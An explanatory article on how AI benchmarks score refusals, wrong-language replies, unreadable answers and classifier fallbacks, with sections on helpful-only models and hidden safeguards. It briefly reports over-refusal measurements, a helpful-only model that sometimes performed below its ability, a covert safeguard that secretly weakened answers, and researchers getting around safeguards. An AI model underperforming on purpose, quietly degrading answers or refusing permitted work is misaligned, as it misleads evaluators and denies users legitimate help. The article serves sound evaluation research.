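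Models that switch languages often switch to English, as Llama3-8B mostly did in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025). But Vij and colleagues found that models answering in Malay and Cantonese mixed in similar languages, which a check for English alone would miss.

Whether a model switches languages can depend on how hard the question is. According to *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the model OLMo-3-7B-Think answered in Chinese on 77.6% of easy Chinese maths problems but only 13.9% of medium ones. If a test had equal numbers of each and the evaluator dropped every reply in the wrong language, about 85% of the remaining replies would be to easy problems, so the model would appear better at maths than it is.

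Safety training can also make a model switch languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes retraining a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests. When the training examples were only in English, the share of replies in the question's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A company that tightens a model's safeguards in English could therefore lower the model's scores in other languages without making it refuse more often.

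### Scoring a right answer in the wrong language

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 Swahili questions correctly, but 20 of those answers are in English. It scores 70 if only the content matters and 50 if the answer must also be in Swahili. A second model that gets 60 right, all in Swahili, would rank lower than the first under the content-only rule but higher if answers must be in Swahili.

Several evaluators avoid this choice by giving two scores. *LinguaMap* (2026) measures accuracy regardless of the reply's language and separately reports the share of replies in the right language. *BabelArena* (2026) does the same for AI agents on multi-step tasks. An agent still gets credit for completing a task in the wrong language, but a single off-language passage reduces its language score for that task to zero. *HealMed* flags wrong-language replies but leaves the flags out of its overall quality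 score.

Human reviewers can also record both whether an answer is correct and what language it is in. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), one reviewer's label reads "correct; answered in English". The same instructions tell reviewers to mark a refusal or an empty reply as incorrect, so a model that knows the answer gets credit if it answers in the wrong language but not if it refuses.

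Giving credit for the content makes sense if the test is meant to measure knowledge. But the content score is a poor guide to how useful the model is to someone who reads only Swahili, so the language score needs to appear beside it.

### Wrong-language replies in value tests

A value test has no right answers, so an evaluator can't credit a reply in the wrong language for being correct and must decide whether to include it in the model's profile. Suppose a test asks a model 100 questions in Swahili and scores each reply from 0 (individualist) to 10 (collectivist). The model answers 60 in Swahili, with an average of 7, and 40 in English, with an average of 4. Its overall average is 5.8, but dropping the English replies raises it to 7. If the model also averages 4 when asked in English, dropping those replies increases the apparent effect of language from 1.8 points to 3.

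Replies to people who ask in Swahili average 5.8 overall, and 7 if only the replies written in Swahili are counted. The 40 English replies may also be about different subjects from the other 60, in which case some of the gap between 4 and 7 comes from the subjects rather than the language.

When Llama 2 answered Chinese questions in English, Pan and Xu kept the answers and translated them into Chinese to compare them with the rest. Dahir instead labelled wrong-language replies "unclear" if they were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

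None of these studies compares a model's cultural profile with and without its wrong-language replies, so how much this choice matters for real models is unknown. Related studies measure the effect of the question's language, with mixed results. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts naming the user's country in English with prompts naming it in the local language. Claude's replies were more collectivist in the local language, while Gemini's appeared to move towards personal autonomy.

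*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), by contrast, found no significant difference between English and Chinese for most of the models and cultural dimensions it tested. It suggests that models may give everyone the same cultural profile. A model's two profiles could also look alike if it answered some of the Chinese prompts in English, so evaluators need to record the language of the reply as well as the question.

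Nguyen and colleagues used a design that could separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's language. They asked 68 questions in English and Norwegian and requested answers to each version in both languages. When the answer was in English, asking in Norwegian cut its average length from 428 words to 268. The researchers didn't measure values, and if any of a model's four answers to a question was missing, they dropped the other three. A value test could use the same four combinations but report how often the model refused in each.

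## Telling a refusal from an unreadable answer

Even when a model replies in the right language, a program still has to turn the reply into a score. For a multiple-choice question, the program can search the reply for a letter, pass the reply to a judge model, or use the probabilities that the tested model gave to the listed options. Any of these methods can mistake a refusal for an answer, or the reverse.

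### Searching for fixed patterns

The simplest method searches for a fixed pattern, such as "Final answer:" followed by a letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a program that tries five patterns in turn. The first is "answer" or "correct answer" followed by a letter. Others are a letter and closing bracket at the end of a line, or a letter and full stop at the start of one. GPT-4o mini then reads the question and the reply and picks a letter, and the program uses the pattern-matching result only if GPT-4o mini gives none.

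The patterns would be unreliable on their own. As printed, the first one matches any letter that follows "answer" and a space. It would extract the "i" of "is" from "The answer is C", and it could turn a refusal such as "I can't answer a question about nerve agents" into a choice of A.

Replies that explain before they answer can also be scored wrongly. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark's scoring program takes the first option letter in the reply, so a reply that discusses option A before settling on C counts as A. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model that tended to explain its answers, scored 48 points below comparable models on that benchmark. On another benchmark, it scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when the reply only had to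 begin with the answer.

A pattern can fail to find an answer, or it can find one that doesn't match the key. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures for 36 open models on 15 tests. It compared a pattern's verdicts with those of a large judge model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, the pattern lowered Qwen-3 32B's measured accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places. Only 0.5 of those points came from replies with no readable answer. On open-ended maths problems, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, 29.0 of them from such replies.

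Recent models still make formatting errors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where a model could lose a whole row of answers because of one missing line. Light repairs, such as removing item labels, raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores for runs that had followed the format stayed the same, so the repairs could change the ranking.

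Extraction errors don't always distort a comparison. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction of Korean answers and rescored the models, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. Extraction errors matter most when they are much more common for some models than for others.

### Reading the first token

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. First-token scoring uses the probabilities at the start of the reply. It compares only the tokens for the listed options and records the most probable one, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

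This method produces an answer even if the model was about to refuse. Suppose a model that would have written "I can't help with that" gives "I" a probability of 97% as its first word, "Sure" 2%, and the four option letters 1% between them, with C the highest at 0.6%. The program ignores the other 99% and records C. If it also rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to 100%, C appears to have a probability of 60%.

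First-token scoring can also record the wrong answer when a reply begins with an option letter. For example, it would record "A possible answer could be C" as A (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*).

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often first-token scores disagreed with written answers in earlier models. They gave three Llama 2 models and three Mistral models 414 questions from American opinion surveys, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. The two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. The smallest model also refused up to 51.4% of the questions. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but some of it was unrelated to safety. When the prompt included a sample answer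 of "C", first-token scoring recorded C for the largest Llama 2 model about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens, so first-token scoring underestimated it overall. But the model refused every question in one subject, moral scenarios, so its written score there was zero. First-token scoring still recorded a letter for each of those questions and marked it correct when it matched the answer.

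The scoring method makes a large difference for newer models too. On one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when a program extracted their written answers. When the program used the probabilities of the options instead, Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and Gemma-4 scored 86.6%, which reversed their order.

One remedy is to supply the opening words of the reply, such as "my answer is", so that an option letter is the likely next token. Cappelletti and colleagues found that this raised Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 72.1%, but Qwen 2 7B's only from 68.9% to 69.1%. Gemma therefore went from 35 points behind Qwen to three points ahead. But this method also leaves the model little room to refuse, so it acts as a strong forced choice.

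An evaluator can also add up the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, propose treating a total below one half as a warning. In one of their tests, the prompt quoted an exam question and asked Qwen3-4B to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, with five numbers to choose from. The model was almost certain to begin with "A", its answer to the exam question. The five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion, but the scoring program could still rescale their probabilities into a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right. They improved modestly when the researchers supplied the opening of the reply.

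First-token scoring can't be used on many closed models because their companies don't release the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 among these models. A leaderboard that uses first-token scores for open models and written answers for closed ones would compare results from two kinds of measurement.

### Asking a second model to judge

A judge model reads the whole reply, so it can classify "I'm not a doctor, but the usual treatment is the third option" as an answer. A capable judge makes far fewer errors than a fixed pattern. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the pattern was right on 88.1% of MMLU replies and Qwen-3 14B on 98.6%. But the smallest Qwen-3 model was right on only 50.2%, so a judge can also do worse than a pattern.

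Partial and unfinished answers are harder to judge. If a reply narrows the choice to B or C without picking one, a judge given C as the correct answer may or may not give credit, depending on its instructions. A length limit might also cut a reply off after "The treaty was signed in 1648, so the answer must be", and a judge could fill in the missing letter and give the model credit for an answer it never wrote.

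A program can also misread the judge's reply. Guo and colleagues examined 131 judge set-ups in OpenCompass, a public collection of evaluation software. In 27 of them, the prompt quotes an exam question with lettered answers, and the program reads the first A or B in the judge's reply as the verdict. A judge that began by answering the exam question could pass or fail a model by accident.

### How the answering method changes a value score

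The instructions for answering a value evaluation can change its result even if every reply is readable. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small open models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. To reduce refusals, he left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life".

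Each model either gave a number directly or reasoned step by step first. It also wrote its replies in one of two ways: greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, or sampling, which picks among the likely tokens at random. Libovický put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between each model's answers and the average American answers. A lower number means a closer match:

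| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 is the closest to American opinion when it answers directly and the furthest from it when it reasons first. Mistral's distance ranges from 0.022 to 0.188 depending on the method, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 1.3 to 3.9 points on a ten-point question. The distance between the American and British populations was 0.009, and between the German and Iranian populations 0.069. Mistral can therefore appear about as close to Americans as Western countries are to each other, or far more distant than Germans are from Iranians.

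Libovický recommends step-by-step prompts with at least 100 samples, whereas most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten. He also warns against reading too much into a model's average being close to the human one. With the method that brought Mistral closest to American averages, the model's answers to different questions were linked much more rigidly than people's answers are.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting survey answers from models simulating human respondents, using 32 million answers. They advise against methods based on token probabilities, which produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models. They suggest first trying methods that restrict output to the listed options. This restriction prevents unreadable answers, but it also prevents refusals unless declining is one of the options.

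### How often refusal detectors are wrong

Evaluators usually count refusals with a list of phrases, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, or a general-purpose judge model. A phrase list can miss polite deflections, and it would mark "I can't give medical advice, but the answer is B" as a refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two detectors with human labels. Phrase matching agreed with the labels on 90.0% of replies, and the trained classifier WildGuard on 96.3%. Those figures exclude the hardest cases, the replies on which the human labellers disagreed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies.

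In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three automated judges agreed with the majority of human labellers on 45 of 50 replies. In the other five, the panel found a refusal where most of the labellers didn't. The labellers split two to one on all five, which suggests that the replies were ambiguous. Partial refusals are especially hard to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the two human labellers agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals.

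Written rules can make the labels more consistent. The rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count a deflection with no real content as a refusal, and a request for clarification as ambiguous. Another evaluator could reasonably label these answers differently, and the refusal rates would then not be comparable.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, label over seven million replies from open models. The judges' labels largely agreed on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990 between their rates across models and tests. They agreed much less on compliance with harmful requests, where the correlation was 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the compliance rate was 0.11% by one judge's labels and 1.12% by the other's. The labels differed mostly on replies that gave indirect help or added a disclaimer.

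The researchers also checked 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and report that a person sided with Llama on 47 and with Qwen on 41. If the judges gave each reply different labels, the person could agree with only one of them per reply, so the two figures can't both be right. The check is therefore poor evidence about which judge is more accurate.

### When detector errors reverse a ranking

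The same audit found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, and Falcon3-7B refused 9.47%. The margins of error, about 0.2 points, account for the choice of prompts but not for mistakes by the judge.

Suppose two models have true refusal rates close to these, and each receives 1,000 harmless prompts. Model A often refuses by deflecting politely, and the detector misses some of those refusals. Model B often adds a disclaimer before it answers, and the detector labels some of those answers as refusals.

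| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True refusals | 110 | 95 |
| Refusals the detector misses | 22 | 5 |
| Answers it mistakes for refusals | 0 | 18 |
| Refusals it reports | 88 | 108 |

The detector classifies 98% of each model's replies correctly, but it puts Model A's refusal rate 2 points below Model B's when it is actually 1.5 points above. The 18 false alarms could also lower Model B's score by up to 1.8 points on a knowledge evaluation that counts refusals as failures.

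The order changes because the detector makes different errors on each model. If it missed 20% of both models' refusals and mistook 2% of both models' answers for refusals, the reported gap would shrink from 1.5 points to about 1.2, but Model A would still have the higher rate. An evaluator needs to check the detector's accuracy separately for each model, since these differences don't show up in an overall accuracy of 98%.

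### Refused, unreadable and unfinished replies

Suppose three models each get 70 of 100 questions right and give no usable answer to another 20. One refused the 20, one answered them in the wrong format, and one ran out of space. Their scores and non-answer rates are identical, but each needs a different remedy:

| Label | What the evaluator sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | The model declines, or a filter blocks the request | Report the refusal, since better extraction can't recover an answer |
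| Unreadable | A complete reply from which the program extracts no answer | Correct the extraction rule and rescore the saved replies |
| Unfinished | An empty reply, an error, or text that stops at a limit | Correct the settings and ask the question again |

A technical failure can make a strong model look ignorant or unwilling. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark limited replies to five tokens, but the service they used to run GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% from chance matches. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

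Another benchmark had models stop at the first line break. Qwen3.6 wrote a line break while it was still reasoning, so its replies came back empty. When the researchers let it finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer, its score rose by 85.9 points. Letting a model finish would not raise its score if it had refused the questions.

Unreadable replies can distort a score in either direction. On a task about the causes of software flaws, the benchmark's program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were right. Gemma-4 scored 100% if the unreadable replies were excluded and 0.2% if they were counted as wrong. It scored 70.9% with standardised settings and a judge model to extract the answers. An evaluator who had labelled the other 998 replies as refusals would have reported a refusal rate of 99.8%, making the model look extremely cautious.

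Some unreadable replies contain no answer to recover. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes replies that gave several contradictory answers or repeated a character endlessly, and leaves them out of its accuracy scores. This favors the models, because a user would have received no usable answer either.

A reply can also fit both labels. When a safety classifier stops a reply partway, the text looks like one cut off by a length limit, and evaluators can tell the two apart only if they saved the stated reason for stopping along with the text.

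## Testing ability and willingness separately

Once an evaluator can tell refusals from other non-answers, they must still decide what the score should describe. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a "practical" test includes a model's refusals and fallbacks, so it measures the product a customer receives. A "pure" test tries to exclude them and measure what the underlying model can do.

### The product or the model

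The case for testing the product, filters included, is that customers can't buy the model without them. If the service declines a third of a clinic's questions, a score from an unfiltered version could lead the clinic to pay for skills it can't use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* warned when Fable 5 was released that the public might not get the performance shown in its published scores. Anyone with an account can also repeat a test of the product to check the result.

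The case for testing the model itself is that a company can change its filters overnight. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, Fable 5 handed over far fewer questions, but its knowledge of biology had not increased. People who track AI progress need a score that doesn't change with the filter. So do people who forecast risk, because a thief who stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that a determined, well-resourced state attacker might have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biology skills.

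The two approaches can give opposite impressions. On tests of skills such as writing code to exploit software flaws, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed the work to that model. A forecaster who saw only Fable 5's scores would conclude that Anthropic's models had barely improved at cyberattacks, and a customer who saw only Mythos 5's would expect help that Fable 5 doesn't give.

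For each test, Anthropic chose one of the two versions and stated which it had used. It also ran its cyberattack tests on Fable 5 with the fallback turned off to check the classifiers. The model made no progress, which was the result the company wanted.

| Decision | Version to test | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | The public service, with the buyer's own settings | Lost work, unless a fallback does it |
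| Forecasting risk | A version with as few refusals as possible | Missing evidence |
| Checking safeguards | The public service, without a fallback | Success on a dangerous request, an error on a harmless one |

### One blocked question in Inspect

Inspect is testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Fallbacks*, part of Inspect's documentation, explains how an evaluator can handle blocked requests.

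Suppose an evaluator uses Inspect to give Fable 5 a 100-question pharmacology test. The model answers 90 questions and gets 81 of them right. A classifier blocks the other 10, including one about the enzyme that a common class of pesticides inhibits.

Under the default settings, Inspect receives a response with no answer to the pesticide question. It logs the reason for stopping as "content_filter", along with the policy area that triggered the classifier, such as "bio". It then passes the response to the scoring program, which typically gives it a zero. UK AISI warns that this zero is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The evaluator can still find the ten blocked questions in the log, but a reader who sees only the final score of 81% can't tell that any questions were blocked.

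The option `fail_on_refusal` turns the block into an error, with a message that names the model and the policy area. Inspect normally stops the whole test when any question produces an error, but the evaluator can set it to continue and leave those questions unscored. Fable 5 then has 81 right answers out of 90, or 90%.

The option `fallback_models` sends a blocked question to up to three other models in turn. Anthropic permits only Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5. Inspect's logs record both the model the evaluator requested and the one that answered. If Opus 4.8 gets eight of the ten blocked questions right, the score is 89%.

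| Setting | Result for the pesticide question | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Zero | 81% |
| `fail_on_refusal` alone | Error, and the test stops | None |
| `fail_on_refusal`, continuing after errors | Error, left unscored | 90% |
| `fallback_models` | Opus 4.8's answer, marked as usual | 89% |

The run with the fallback is the most useful of the four, because the evaluator can work out the other two scores from its log. Removing the ten answers from Opus 4.8 gives 90%, and marking them wrong gives 81%. But Anthropic's API doesn't report why it blocked a question if a fallback then answers it, so an evaluator who wants separate counts of biology and cybersecurity blocks needs a run without the fallback.

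These options apply only to blocks by a classifier. If Fable 5 itself writes "I can't help with that", Inspect treats the sentence as an ordinary reply and no fallback runs, so the question will usually score zero under every setting. The evaluator would need a refusal detector to find such refusals.

The same command can also give different results depending on which service hosts the model. Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Inspect shows a warning and ignores the option, so the pharmacology score would be 81% there instead of 89%. One of Inspect's ready-made agents retries a refused step three times by default and another doesn't retry at all, so their refusal rates aren't comparable.

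A judge model can also refuse, for example when grading an answer about poisons. If the evaluator turns on `fail_on_refusal` for the whole test, the judge's refusals also count as errors. The error message includes the refusing model's role, and the evaluator can exempt the judge from this setting.

### Helpful-only models

Turning off the classifiers doesn't remove the refusals that a model learned in training, so companies test for dangerous abilities with internal helpful-only models, which they train to assist without the usual refusals. Otherwise, a model that refused every question about weapons would score zero on a weapons test, and the company might conclude that the model needed no safeguards.

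Anthropic's tests of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5 show how a company divides the work. Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model for three kinds of test:

- attempts by experts to find out how much the model could contribute to a weapons programme
- trials that compared people who had the model with people who didn't
- automated tests on known biological weapons

It used the final Mythos 5 where it didn't expect refusals to lower the results, as in a task on modelling RNA sequences.

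In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model while three had only the internet, and outside experts graded their plans. Anthropic reports that the model helped significantly, although a comparison group of three is too small to show by how much. If the chemists working with the model had used Fable 5 instead, its classifiers would have sent most of their requests to Opus 4.8, and the trial would have measured the older model.

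Based on all its tests, Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It then applied the protections its policy requires at that level.

A helpful-only model is still an imperfect measure of ability. Anthropic did not directly compare the earlier, helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version also showed some tendency to consider refusing or to perform below its ability on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this didn't affect its conclusions, but it could have made the scores slightly too low.

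Testing a helpful-only model works much less well for evaluating values, because training a model to refuse may also change the opinions it gives when it does answer. The helpful-only model's political answers could therefore differ from those of the model trained to refuse.

Outside evaluators rarely get helpful-only models, because someone who misused a copy could get the dangerous help that testers are checking for. Anthropic gives some outside testers versions without harmlessness training, but it chooses the testers. Access to the less restricted public-facing versions is also limited. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it was released in September. Ranking models by ability would require an equivalent version from every company included. Without those versions, readers have to rely on each company's account of its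 own model, produced with its own methods.

### Safeguards that evaluators couldn't see

Every correction described so far depends on knowing which answers are missing. For a short time in June 2026, a safeguard in Fable 5 hid this information.

In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever any of three classifiers triggered a fallback. The system card described a fourth safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. According to the original text, reproduced by Interconnects, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective, possibly by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or using a small amount of extra training.

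Anthropic added the safeguard to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics wanted a tool either to do what they asked or to refuse openly. Interconnects asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for other dangers. The day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. The revised version works like the other classifiers, and Anthropic warned that the change might mean more false alarms for users.

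For an evaluator, a visible false alarm is much easier to deal with than a hidden limit. The evaluator can count visible refusals and calculate the worst-case bounds. A secretly weakened answer looks like any other answer. If h is the share of questions affected, a is the model's normal accuracy and w is its accuracy when weakened, the evaluator sees only the total:

score = (1 − h)a + hw

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of AI engineering. The safeguard may not have affected any answers. Or it may have acted on a fifth of the questions, with the model scoring 30% on those and 80% on the rest. That also gives 70%, because (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 80) = 70. Many other combinations would too. Repeating the test or adding similar questions wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the safeguard would affect the new results in the same way. Weighting the unaffected answers more heavily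 wouldn't help either, because nobody outside the company knows which ones they are.

A comparison with an unrestricted version could reveal the difference, but few outsiders had one. The 0.03% figure covers all traffic, so it offers little reassurance about a benchmark on training language models, which could consist almost entirely of requests that the safeguard targeted.

Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, so an evaluator who read the system card could treat scores on AI engineering with suspicion. If a company didn't disclose such a safeguard, an evaluator would probably conclude from the lower score that the model lacked ability.

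### The ARC Prize decision

Safeguards can also keep a model out of a test altogether. The ARC Prize Foundation tests leading models on reasoning puzzles that it keeps off the internet, so that models can't learn the answers beforehand. Testing a commercial model requires sending these puzzles to the company's servers, so ARC Prize requires every company to agree to keep none of the prompts or replies, a policy called zero data retention.

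Anthropic stopped offering those terms with Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the new 30-day retention rule applied even to organisations that previously had zero retention. By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained data, but an approved reviewer could look at material that automated systems had flagged. The company had said it wouldn't train models on the data. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it justified keeping the data on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only when its systems can compare many requests.

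The foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms, and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The risk of a leak was probably small, but the foundation can't make a leaked puzzle secret again, and an exception for Anthropic would have been unfair to companies that had accepted the rule.

The retention rule no longer seems to be an obstacle. In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it finishes a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. It has no Fable 5 score for ARC-AGI-3, the newest test, but several models from other companies also lack one, so the retention rule may not be the reason. Fable 5.2 has scores on all three tests.

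### What a leaderboard would need to publish

A reader who disagrees with an evaluator's scoring rule should be able to apply another one. For a single knowledge evaluation, four counts per model are enough to apply several rules. In the pharmacology example, Fable 5 got 81 questions right and nine wrong, and Opus 4.8 got eight of the blocked questions right and two wrong. From these counts, a reader can calculate the refusals-as-failures score (81%), the answered-only score (90%), the blended score (89%) and the range of scores that Fable 5 could have earned by answering everything (81% to 91%).

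The counts aren't enough to compare two models on the questions that both answered, or to see whether refusals cluster in one subject. For that, the reader needs a record of each question. The minimum would be:

- an identifier and a subject for each question
- the outcome of each attempt, labelled as right, wrong, blocked by a classifier, refused by the model, unreadable or unfinished
- the name of the model that wrote each answer, and the mark that any fallback answer received
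- the model version, the date, the service and harness used, and the settings for safeguards, fallbacks, retries and reply length
- the weight of each test, if the leaderboard combines several into an index

A value evaluation would also need to report where each answer falls on the scale. Readers could then drop the refusals, score them at the midpoint, or leave out every question that any model declined.

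ARC Prize already publishes much of this for its public puzzles, including the models' replies, the score on each task, the cost and the settings. If it leaves out a result for one of a model's reasoning levels, it explains why. It also labels ARC-AGI-3 scores by whether the model ran in a standard harness or one that uses the model developer's own features for managing long tasks.

Those labels matter because companies dispute the choice of settings. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, but OpenAI said its model would outscore Claude Opus 5 with two additional settings. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all API users, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

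Evaluators can do most of this while keeping a test private. For example, they can publish that a model refused question 41, a toxicology question, and that the fallback answered it correctly, without revealing the question's text.

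## Do scoring rules push companies to loosen safeguards?

If refusals lower a model's score, the company behind it can raise the score by making the model more capable or by making it refuse less. Refusing less is a problem if some of the refusals were preventing harm. The argument that scoring rules push companies in that direction has three steps:

1. Refusals cost a model points.
2. Points affect a company's sales and reputation.
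3. Reducing refusals is cheaper than improving a model's abilities.

The first step requires scores for the same run with and without refusals counted as failures, and Fable 5's two GPQA Diamond scores meet that requirement. Some evaluators have good reasons to count refusals as failures. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate text-based environments, does so because a simulator that won't respond is useless. It tested 20 models, and all 3,696 recorded filter blocks came from four Claude models, so how blocks were scored affected only Anthropic's results on this benchmark.

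The second step would need evidence that customers chose another model because refusals had lowered a score, but the available evidence is less direct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool because people use them to choose models. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, so they presumably expect to benefit. The computer science researchers in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough filters. If customers do the same, a fall from first place to second may have little effect on a company's sales, while a fall to 94th could remove its model from consideration.

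For the third step, we need to compare the effort and risks involved. Reducing refusals can be as easy as adding a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* quotes a suggested system prompt for Meta's Llama 4 models that includes "do not refuse political prompts". Making a model more knowledgeable usually takes more training. But weaker safeguards can harm a company in other ways. After researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw the model for 19 days.

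Even if all three steps hold, they show only that companies have a motive, not that any company acted on it. Better evidence would be internal records, or a model that began answering benchmark questions while still refusing similar requests from users. Companies rarely publish either kind of information.

### Loosening and better aim

A fall in refusals can mean two different things. Loosening means that a model refuses fewer dangerous requests as well as fewer harmless ones. Better aim means that it refuses fewer harmless requests but still declines the dangerous ones. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 harmless questions and 100 dangerous ones:

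| Filter | Harmless questions refused | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 95 |
| Loosened | 100 | 70 |
| Better aimed | 100 | 95 |

A knowledge evaluation with only harmless questions can't distinguish the last two filters. If refusals count as failures, either change raises the highest possible score from 70% to 90%, but loosening the filter is easier because it may only require a higher threshold for blocking.

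Making a safeguard more precise takes more work than loosening it. To improve Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what to block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. The whole process took several weeks.

A press report was headlined *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), while Anthropic described the change as a reduction in false positives. Anthropic's description fits the details better. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks came mostly from everyday health and educational questions, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic also says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. However, its announcement gives no before-and-after rates for dangerous requests,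 so outsiders can't rule out some loosening.

A company can also change its definition of a dangerous request. If it starts allowing a category that it used to block, its reported false positives may fall even if the classifier hasn't become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Whether this counts as loosening depends on whether the old definition was too broad.

### Companies that count refusals as faults

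Several companies measure refusals and present a lower rate as an improvement. In its 2025 test of political bias, OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, written from perspectives that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the replies from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better, on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
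- amplifying the user's political language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of an issue
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

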